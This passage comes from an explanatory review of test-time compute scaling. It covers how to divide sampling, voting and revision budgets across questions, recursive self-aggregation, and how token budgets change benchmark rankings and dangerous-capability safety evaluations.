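A single chain of revisions worked best on easy questions, and splitting the budget among several chains worked best on harder ones. Choosing the split by difficulty matched ordinary best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256. The revision model turned about 38 percent of its right answers into wrong ones, so the program used a verifier or a vote to choose from the whole chain instead of returning the last answer.

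The saving doesn't count the samples used to measure difficulty. Going from 256 samples to 64 saves 192 per question, but sorting the questions by difficulty used 2,048 for each. Using a verifier's average score instead of the answer key gave similar groups but still needed all those samples. An operator would need a way to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

Snell and colleagues also asked when a small model with extra computation beats one with 14 times as many parameters. If both options must cost the same, including training, the small model can use

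14 + 39/R

times its normal computation per question, where R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number used in training. At R = 0.16 the multiple is about 258, and at R = 22 it is about 16. The small model did better on easy and medium questions or with light use, and the large one on hard questions or with heavy use. An operator choosing between two models that someone else has already trained gets a multiple of only 14.

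*Inference Scaling Laws* also compared model sizes at equal computation. On competition mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Llemma model beat the 34-billion one until the budget reached 128 samples from the smaller model, which took about as much computation as 26 from the larger. Beyond that point, the smaller model's accuracy had levelled off and the larger one overtook it. The paper's tree search divided a fixed number of continuations among the partial solutions at each step, giving more to those with higher scores. Using this search, the 7B model beat the 34B model using ordinary voting at every budget tested.

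### How the choice looks for reasoning models

Those models wrote short solutions by default. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models, six of them reasoning models, on AIME and GPQA Diamond. They recommend a plurality vote for every model when the budget is large, on both easy and hard questions.

For small budgets, the paper's advice depends on the model. For DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and DAPO-32B, short traces were right at least as often as long ones on both easy and hard questions, so it recommends starting many traces at once and returning the answer of the first to finish. Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and a distilled version of R1 did better with long traces on hard questions, so it recommends one ordinary trace for them. Using the wrong rule can lower the score sharply. On 60 AIME problems, replacing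 a vote over eight traces with the first to finish lowered QwQ's score from 49 to 45 and Qwen3-32B's from 51 to 24.

Stopping at the first finished trace saves time, but it appears to save much less computation than the paper suggests. For QwQ, the paper reports 10,400 tokens per question, compared with 106,000 for the vote. But if eight traces run in parallel until the shortest ends at about 9,600 tokens, they generate about 77,000 tokens in total. The reported figure seems to leave out the seven unfinished traces.

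Agarwal and colleagues tested a search that kept the most probable partial solutions, and widening it left accuracy flat or lowered it. Unlike the searches from 2024, it had no verifier. They did not test revision, so their results don't overturn the finding that revision suits easy questions.

The best split also changes if the budget is waiting time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer traces with voting on 500 competition problems, using a successor of s1-32B. Longer traces needed fewer tokens for the same accuracy, but voting reached that accuracy up to 1.6 times faster because its traces ran in parallel.

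### Writing a better answer from several samples

A program can also combine sampling with revision by having the model read several of its own solutions and write a better one. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, repeat this over several rounds:

```
self_aggregation(x, n, k, t):
    for i = 1 to n:
        trace[i] = write(x)
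    repeat t - 1 times:
        for i = 1 to n:
            group = k different traces, drawn at random
            new[i] = write(x, group, request for a better solution)
        trace = new
    return answer(one trace, drawn at random)
```

With n = 1 and k = 1, this is ordinary self-refinement. With more traces, the model can take a correct step from a solution that ended in a wrong answer and use it in another solution. The last line can also be a vote.

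The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct with n = 16, k = 4 and t = 10:

| Benchmark | One answer | Ten steps of self-refinement | Vote over 160 samples | Self-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9% | 53.3% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2% | 39.2% | 35.0% | 47.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 49.6% | 51.4% | Not applicable | 56.7% |
| SuperGPQA | 41.9% | 43.5% | 48.2% | 47.4% |

Voting and self-aggregation used the same number of generated solutions, but self-refinement used only about a sixteenth as many. AIME and HMMT have 30 problems each, so self-aggregation's lead over voting is about one and a half problems on AIME and four on HMMT.

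Comparing the methods at an equal number of solutions ignores the cost of re-reading earlier solutions. Over ten rounds, the model writes 160 solutions and re-reads earlier ones 576 times. At the running example's prices, with 500-token solutions, that costs $704 per 1,000 questions, compared with $416 for the vote. The model must also generate 5,000 tokens in sequence instead of 500. Voting accuracy has usually levelled off by 160 samples, though, so spending the difference on more samples would probably not close the gap.

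This result is better than what debate achieved in most tests with equal budgets. One possible reason is that the model reads only four of the 16 solutions in each call, so a common mistake takes longer to spread. Another is that the model is newer than most of those in the debate tests. The experiments can't separate the two explanations.

In the mathematics tests, the chance that the pool held at least one right answer stayed about the same from round to round, while the share of right answers in the pool rose towards that level. Self-aggregation therefore seems to work mostly by spreading right answers already in the pool. A larger n raises the chance of having a right answer to spread, but the share then needs more rounds or larger groups to catch up. Most of the benefit of larger groups came from using two solutions instead of one, with little gain beyond three. *Towards Better Exploration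 in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses n = 12, k = 3 and t = 5, chosen as the setting that took the least compute while performing close to the best in the original experiments. It needs 60 solutions instead of 160.

Parallel-Distill-Refine (see the discussion of latency) passes on less text between rounds: a short summary of the drafts or a few selected drafts. On AIME 2024, with about 49,000 tokens generated in sequence, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.9 percent with one long trace, 81.5 percent with repeated refinement of a single answer, and 86.7 percent with Parallel-Distill-Refine.

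That comparison leaves out the tokens used for the discarded drafts. When Madaan and colleagues gave both iterative methods the same total of 442,000 tokens, refining a single answer 17 times scored 90.4 percent and Parallel-Distill-Refine scored 90.6. The parallel method generated only 172,000 of those tokens in sequence, so its advantage was speed. For a user who pays by the token and can wait, refining one answer was usually more efficient.

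The step between rounds can lower accuracy. When the researchers passed on only wrong drafts, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was better at recovering from bad drafts. How the program condenses the drafts also affects accuracy. At the highest reasoning budget on AIME 2025, o3-mini scored 83.5 percent when a summary covered all the drafts and 72.1 percent when each call received two random drafts.

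Training a model only to answer directly can make it worse at combining answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the accuracy of self-aggregation in four of five tests by Venkatraman and colleagues. Adding training prompts with several candidate solutions gave better results than ordinary training in all five.

A fixed schedule uses as much compute on an easy question as on a hard one. *ODSA* (2026) criticizes self-aggregation for this and instead has a model control the mix of sampling and revision. Repetition can limit the gain from building on earlier attempts, so *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) lets the model choose whether to use an earlier solution.

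Some commercial products have built-in modes of this kind, such as the four-subagent Ultra mode of GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the developer fixes most of the procedure, customers can usually compare such a mode with one they build themselves only by price and accuracy. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, self-aggregation raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8 to 59.3 percent. It scored higher than Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and cost about a tenth as much.

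### Sharing a total across questions

With a perfect verifier, the best way to divide a fixed number of samples is to give each one to the question where it adds most. If a question already has n samples, another one helps only if all n were wrong and the new one is right. It therefore adds

p(1 − p)ⁿ

to the expected number of solved questions. In the running example:

| Sample | Gain on the easier question | Gain on the harder question |
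|---|---|---|
| First | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Second | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Third | 0.096 | 0.144 |
| Fourth | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| Fifth | 0.015 | 0.052 |

The second sample adds the same amount on both questions, but each later sample adds more on the harder question than on the easier one. With 14 samples, the rule gives five to the easier question and nine to the harder one. The next sample would then add about 0.006 on the easier question or 0.004 on the harder one, so the marginal gains are nearly equal.

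The improvement is small. Taking seven samples per question solves 98.5 percent of the questions on average, and the split of five and nine solves 99.0 percent. Using the verifier's results during sampling helps more. A program that alternates between the two questions and drops each one as soon as an answer passes solves 99.9 percent with the same limit of 14 samples. It uses only about 4.2 samples on average and doesn't require knowing p.

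Voting leads to a very different division, because more votes lower accuracy on the harder question. That question should get one sample and the easier one 13. Average accuracy would then be 58.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for seven samples each. But the program can't identify the harder question from the samples, because both questions produce answers in a 60 to 40 split. It would have to use the wording of the questions or experience with similar ones.

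### Learning where to spend

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn the marginal-gain rule into a price. For each question x, the program picks the budget b that maximises

accuracy(x, b) − λ · cost(b)

where λ is the price of computation. In the running example with a perfect verifier, a price of 0.1 per sample buys two samples for the easier question and three for the harder one. A higher price never increases total spending, so the program can search for the price that fits the budget. Spending moves in jumps, however. In the example, a price just above 0.24 buys two samples in total, and one just below buys four. With a large batch of questions, these jumps hardly matter.

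The price rule needs the model's accuracy on each question at every budget, which is unknown for a new question. The researchers therefore calculated the best allocations for 200 competition problems, using 48 recorded answers to each, and trained a classifier to predict those allocations from features such as length, keywords and one model call that takes little compute. The best allocations gave one vote to the easiest questions and to those the model could not solve, and many votes to questions in between.

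With a target of three samples per question, the results on the competition problems were:

| Model | Fixed number | Random allocation | Classifier | Best allocation in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.7% | 53.4% | 57.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.4% | 48.7% | 52.6% | 53.8% |

The fixed baseline could use only 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples per question, so it used two, and a vote over two samples does no better than one sample. Random allocation is the fairer comparison because it used nearly three samples per question. The classifier used slightly fewer than random allocation and still beat it by about 4 points.

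Even that lead is probably overstated. The classifier's results varied by only about 0.1 points between random train-test splits. With 40 test questions, they should vary by several points, so the scores probably include questions used in training. In a separate test with ten random splits, the classifier picked the best allocation 82 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent or more in the main results. Linear classifiers learned almost nothing and gave nearly every question one sample.

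Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, learn during the run instead, without a trained classifier. They treat the problem as a bandit, the standard model of a gambler who learns which slot machines pay while playing them:

1. Mark every question as active.
2. Draw a few new answers to each active question and score them.
3. Drop a question once an answer's score reaches a set threshold.
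4. Repeat until the budget runs out or no question is active.

At equal budgets, versions of this method gained up to 11.1 points on competition mathematics and 10.8 on AIME 2025. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, they raised coverage by up to 11.2 points.

The method assumes an accurate scorer, and the paper treats checking against known answers as accurate scoring. A weaker scorer can pass a wrong answer, and the method then stops working on that question. Impossible questions never pass, so they stay active to the end. Zuo and Zhu therefore also test rules that favour some active questions over others, such as those with more varied answers. When checking takes most of the compute, the algorithm of Xue and colleagues, covered under best-of-n, similarly divides a verification budget among candidate answers.

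### Leaving the division to the model

A simpler idea is to put all the questions into one prompt, state the total budget and let the model decide how to divide it. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* on seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. The tests were exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. The model could see each problem's point value and could work in any order, skip problems or return to them.

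The models mostly worked through the problems in the order given. Later problems tended to receive fewer tokens, and this tendency was stronger on longer exams: the correlation between a problem's position and its tokens was −0.17 with five problems and −0.48 with 20. Point values had almost no effect. Across the five smaller models, the share of problems seriously attempted fell from 80 percent with five problems to 40 percent with 20.

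To test whether the models picked good problems, the researchers ran each problem separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They then ranked the problems by points per token, counting failed problems as zero. In 10-problem exams, the problems a model worked on matched the top of this ranking no better than chance. On average, 32 percent of the reasoning went to problems the same model had failed even in the separate runs.

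When the easiest problems were worth the most points, putting the hardest ones first lowered the two DeepSeek-V4 models' scores by 16 to 19 points. The models worked through the problems in the order given and spent their tokens on the hardest, least valuable ones. An instruction to plan the budget raised the share of problems that the smaller models attempted in the longest exams by 14 percentage points, but it did not shift effort towards more valuable problems.

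Sharing one budget across five problems in a single prompt scored 2.6 points higher on average than giving each problem its own prompt and a fifth of the budget. With ten problems, the two approaches scored about the same. With 20, the shared budget scored 5.0 points lower and did worse for all seven models. Some of that loss may come from interference between problems in the same prompt, which separate prompts avoid.

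### A decision procedure

An operator first needs to know whether the task has a check that rarely passes a wrong answer. They can test a check by running it on answers to a few dozen labelled questions and counting how many of the passing answers are wrong.

**If there is such a check:**

1. Start with one low-effort attempt per question and drop every question whose answer passes.
2. Spend the rest on the questions still unsolved, either with more samples or at a higher effort setting. A pilot can show which solves more per dollar.
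3. If the check explains a failure, as a failed test does, include revision in the pilot.
4. Cap the spending on each question so that impossible ones don't use up the budget.

**If there is no such check, but a program can tell whether two answers match:**

1. Lengthen the single trace until accuracy on labelled questions levels off. Voting can't rescue a question on which the model's most common answer is wrong.
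2. Add votes, and stop early once the leading answer is safe.
3. If the budget covers dozens of solutions and the user can wait, compare self-aggregation with voting at the same price.
4. Give every question the same maximum number of votes, unless a trained allocator beats random allocation at the same average cost on questions it has not seen.

**If answers can't be matched either**, as with essays and plans, the starting point is one trace at a well-chosen effort setting. The operator can then have the model combine several drafts and ask people to compare the results with single drafts, without telling them which is which. If the drafts are nearly identical, combining them is unlikely to be worth the extra compute.

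In all three cases, a batch of more than a few questions should go out as separate requests, each with its own limit, so that the program, rather than the model, divides the budget. If the questions have to share one prompt, the most valuable ones that need the least compute should come first.

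## Reporting what a model can do at each budget

A published benchmark score usually gives a model's accuracy at only one budget. Suppose model A scores 50 percent with 1 million tokens per task and 52 percent with 10 million, while model B scores 40 and 65 percent at the same budgets. A ranks first at the smaller budget and B at the larger one, so a reader who sees results for only one budget can't tell that the ranking depends on it.

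### Rankings that change with the budget

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, measured such reversals by running four open-weight models with output limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens:

| Benchmark | Limit in tokens | Best model | Second-best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% | gpt-oss-20b, 48.6% |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 94.9% | Qwen3 32B, 91.7% |
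| MATH-500 | 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3% | gpt-oss-20b, 48.2% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 70.8% | Llama 3.3 70B, 67.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 512 | Llama 3.1 8B, 21.2% | Llama 3.3 70B, 13.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 51.0% | Llama 3.3 70B, 50.0% |

The reversal on GSM8K is statistically reliable at both limits. On the two harder benchmarks, the leads at 4,096 tokens are within the margin of error.

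Many of the low-budget results mainly measure brevity, because an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong. Llama 3.1 8B led on GPQA with 21.2 percent, which is below the score expected from random guessing among four options. Even at 4,096 tokens, Qwen3 32B hit the limit on 59.7 percent of the GPQA questions. On the MATH-500 questions that all four models finished within that limit, Qwen3 scored highest, at 86.7 percent. An operator who has to keep the limit should still choose by the scores on all questions, but one who can raise it should test Qwen3 again.

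### What small budgets hide

Agents that call tools over many steps can use thousands of times more tokens than this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran such agents with up to 50 million tokens per task and sometimes more. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, describes a model's ability by its scaling curve on a set of tasks, called a capability curve. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

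In AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Agents solved about 8 percent of these tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On two software benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25 percent.

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run of each task with the time a skilled person would need, both on its own cyber tasks and on software tasks from METR, another testing organisation. Token use rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert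 about 20 hours.

The token budget also affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes at a given success rate. For the best models on the cyber tasks, the 80 percent horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the fitted trend in horizons was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. For example, if horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, they would double about every three months at the larger one.

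AISI calculated the horizons for smaller budgets by ignoring successes that came after the cut-off. An agent told it had only 2.5 million tokens might work differently and solve more tasks within that limit, so this method may overstate the difference between budgets.

### Where extra tokens stop helping

The size of the gain depends on where the comparison starts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's detailed paper, compare their largest budgets with the upper end of the budgets that published tests normally use. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

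| Benchmark | Usual budget, upper end | Largest budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

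The two software rows are consistent with the gain of about 25 percent, which is measured from 1 million tokens. Most of that gain comes at budgets that published tests with higher limits already allow. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied greatly between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks.

The clearest exception is HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens and a budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its work, for instance by running code, and the models had no tools on this benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or that the grading model may have missed improvements.

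When making a single run longer stops improving results, another way of using the same budget may still help. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate runs, the chance that at least one HealthBench answer passed a fixed quality mark rose from 50 to 78 percent. On FrontierMath, dividing the budget raised the chance of success only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent. These figures measure coverage, so a user would still need a way to pick the good answer.

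### What to put beside the score

A useful report gives scores at several budgets, states which tokens count, and describes the whole procedure. Suppose an agent solves 31 percent of a set of tasks within 1 million tokens, 40 percent within 5 million and 43 percent within 10 million, where the test stops. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast such a curve is still rising by comparing the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

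slope = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

In the example, the slope is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Growth counts as weak if the slope is below 1. By this measure, every model was still improving on TerminalBench and the narrow cyber tasks when it reached the cap.

One or two lucky successes can push the slope above the cut-off of 1. Each FrontierMath curve is based on 60 runs, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points to the score and brings the slope to 5.5. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs each, two such successes are enough. A report should therefore give the number of runs and an interval for the slope.

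A larger budget can directly help only runs that used up their tokens. In the condition without feedback, 34.5 percent of TerminalBench runs did so, compared with none on HealthBench, where every run ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers.

Reports should also state the scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit many answers and counted a task as solved from the first correct submission, even if the model later changed its answer. A curve calculated this way can never fall as the budget grows. When they scored only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, results dropped on most benchmarks.

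Feedback during the run matters for the same reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points without it. Someone attacking a computer system often has such feedback because they can see whether the attack worked.

### Comparing an agent's spending with a person's

Tokens are a poor unit for comparing agents with people, so METR (2026) uses dollars. Its expenditure horizon is the budget beyond which a person achieves more than the agent for the same money. A separate METR review compares this measure with several others.

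METR's rough estimate for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is that each further 1 percent improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. Suppose people can always buy improvements at that price. An invented agent achieves 1 percent for $100, 2 percent for $1,000 and 3 percent for $10,000, gaining 1 point with each tenfold increase. The measures then give:

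| Measure | Value in the example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed spending of $1,000 | 2% | It misleads if the score is still rising |
| Score where the curve levels off | None | The curve may never level off |
| Spending needed for a 2% improvement | $1,000 | The agent may never reach the target |
| Gain per tenfold increase in spending | 1 point | The curve may have no regular shape |
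| Expenditure horizon | About $7,100 | The agent may be better at every budget |
| Largest saving compared with a person | About $4,000 | People may be unable to match the agent's score |
| Human cost divided by agent cost for a 2% improvement | 5 | The ratio may change with the target |

The largest saving comes from spending about $1,100 on the agent, for an improvement that would cost about $5,100 in human labour. The cost ratio (human cost divided by agent cost) falls from 5 for a 2 percent improvement to 0.75 for a 3 percent improvement, where the agent costs more than a person. Quoting either ratio alone would hide this drop. However, METR points out that a cost ratio can still be used when agents beat people at every budget, in which case the expenditure horizon has no finite value.

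According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best horizons on NanoGPT were in the low thousands of dollars, while people had put in about $250,000 of work in total. The newest models METR tested were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so current models probably have higher horizons.

Knowing what a person would charge for the same work also helps to interpret an agent's rising bill. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from taking on larger tasks. Suppose an agent's bill rises from $10 to $100 per job. If the agent has moved from jobs a person would do for $100 to jobs a person would do for $1,000, it still costs a tenth as much as a person. If it is still doing the $100 jobs, it now costs as much as a person.

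### What a safety test can miss

Developers and governments test whether models could help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and use the results to decide on safeguards. A dangerous ability may appear only at a larger budget than the one tested. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent at 50 million. The higher success rate could cross a threshold for stronger safeguards that the lower one doesn't reach.

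In his Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown estimates that most safety evaluations cost less than $100, while a determined attacker such as a state could easily spend $10 million on running a model. He argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, that evaluators should publish performance as a curve against compute. He also argues there that developers' preparedness frameworks, which set out how they respond to dangerous abilities, should account for realistic high-budget use. In the slides, he adds that safety evaluations should project results to budgets beyond those tested.

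Brown also sees expensive runs as an early warning, because an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold fall. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) calculates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the cost of reaching a given score on one benchmark index fell about 73-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold fall would take just over two years, which is still short compared with the time it takes to write a law or replace vulnerable software.

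No test can cover every budget, so the tester has to decide whose budget matters. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking what an actor with given resources could get from the model in a given time. A test for misuse by individuals might stop at a few thousand dollars, while a test for misuse by states would need a much larger budget or a forecast of what the model could do with one.

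### Rules based on training compute

Some rules select models for scrutiny based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. These thresholds don't include compute used after training. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) explores this problem.

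Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds, yet matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This shows that training compute is an unreliable guide to ability, but it doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because both models reason at length.

Ruiloba Portilla argues that the thresholds remain useful. In his data, models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget, and returns to extra tokens diminished in every period. The best models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, while the best trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. He reports that models with a tenth of the training compute need about 25 times as many tokens (1.4 orders of magnitude), although these token counts imply only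 about 14 times. At these rates, a model trained with a thousandth of the compute would need roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens to match the larger one's score, and its own score would probably level off first.

The comparison groups different models by training compute, so differences in age and training methods may explain part of the gap. His benchmarks consist largely of questions with short answers, whereas AISI's curves were still rising on long cyber tasks. A training-compute threshold is therefore better for choosing which models to test than for judging what they can do. It can also miss a smaller model run with a very large budget. Goemans and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

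Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. This could work for models that a company runs on its own servers. If the weights are public, users can set any reasoning budget they can pay for, so the proposal relies instead on disclosure in the model's documentation.

### Paying for larger tests

The practical objection is cost. In AISI's March tests, a run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, testing one model five times on each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,500, which a government or large developer can afford. Further gains quickly become more expensive, because each doubling of the budget raised success by about the same number of points.

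Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Cost per success falls at first as successes appear, then rises once most extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. It can reach its minimum long before the success rate levels off. In AISI's illustration, an agent succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 percent at 50 million. If success rises with the logarithm of the budget and every run uses its full allowance, cost per success is lowest at about 2.9 million tokens, where the agent succeeds only 8 percent of the time. Testing at that budget shows how cheaply an attacker could succeed, but greatly understates how often the model can succeed in a longer run.

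Testers can save money by stopping repeats once an estimate is precise. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a program, optstop, that tracks uncertainty for each task and each group of tasks. It stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing, and it requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 percent. In nine test settings, it cut the planned runs by 57 to 97 percent without changing the conclusions. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, also proposes matching the number of test items to the precision a decision needs.

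Stopping repeats early will save less on expensive agent tests. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind optstop, describes a design with 200 items and ten repetitions of each, which leaves many repeats to cut. An agent test may have only five runs per task, and cutting repeats doesn't shorten a run of 50 million tokens. Measuring rare successes also takes many runs. If an agent fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes 299 failures in a row, or about $3,000 per task at $10 a run.

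Forecasting from smaller runs could save more compute. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk over orders of magnitude more queries than were tested. The method covers many separate queries to a model, but doesn't predict what one agent might achieve in a much longer run.

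Methods for forecasting longer runs are less developed, and AISI is still working on them. There were no completions of The Last Ones below 30 million tokens, so a forecast based on completions in that range would have had only zeros as data, although partial progress through the 32 steps would have given some information. The gains Tillman describes beyond the lengths used in training add uncertainty. Testers can check a forecasting method on models they have already run at large budgets by fitting it to the first 5 million tokens and comparing its prediction with the result at 50 million.
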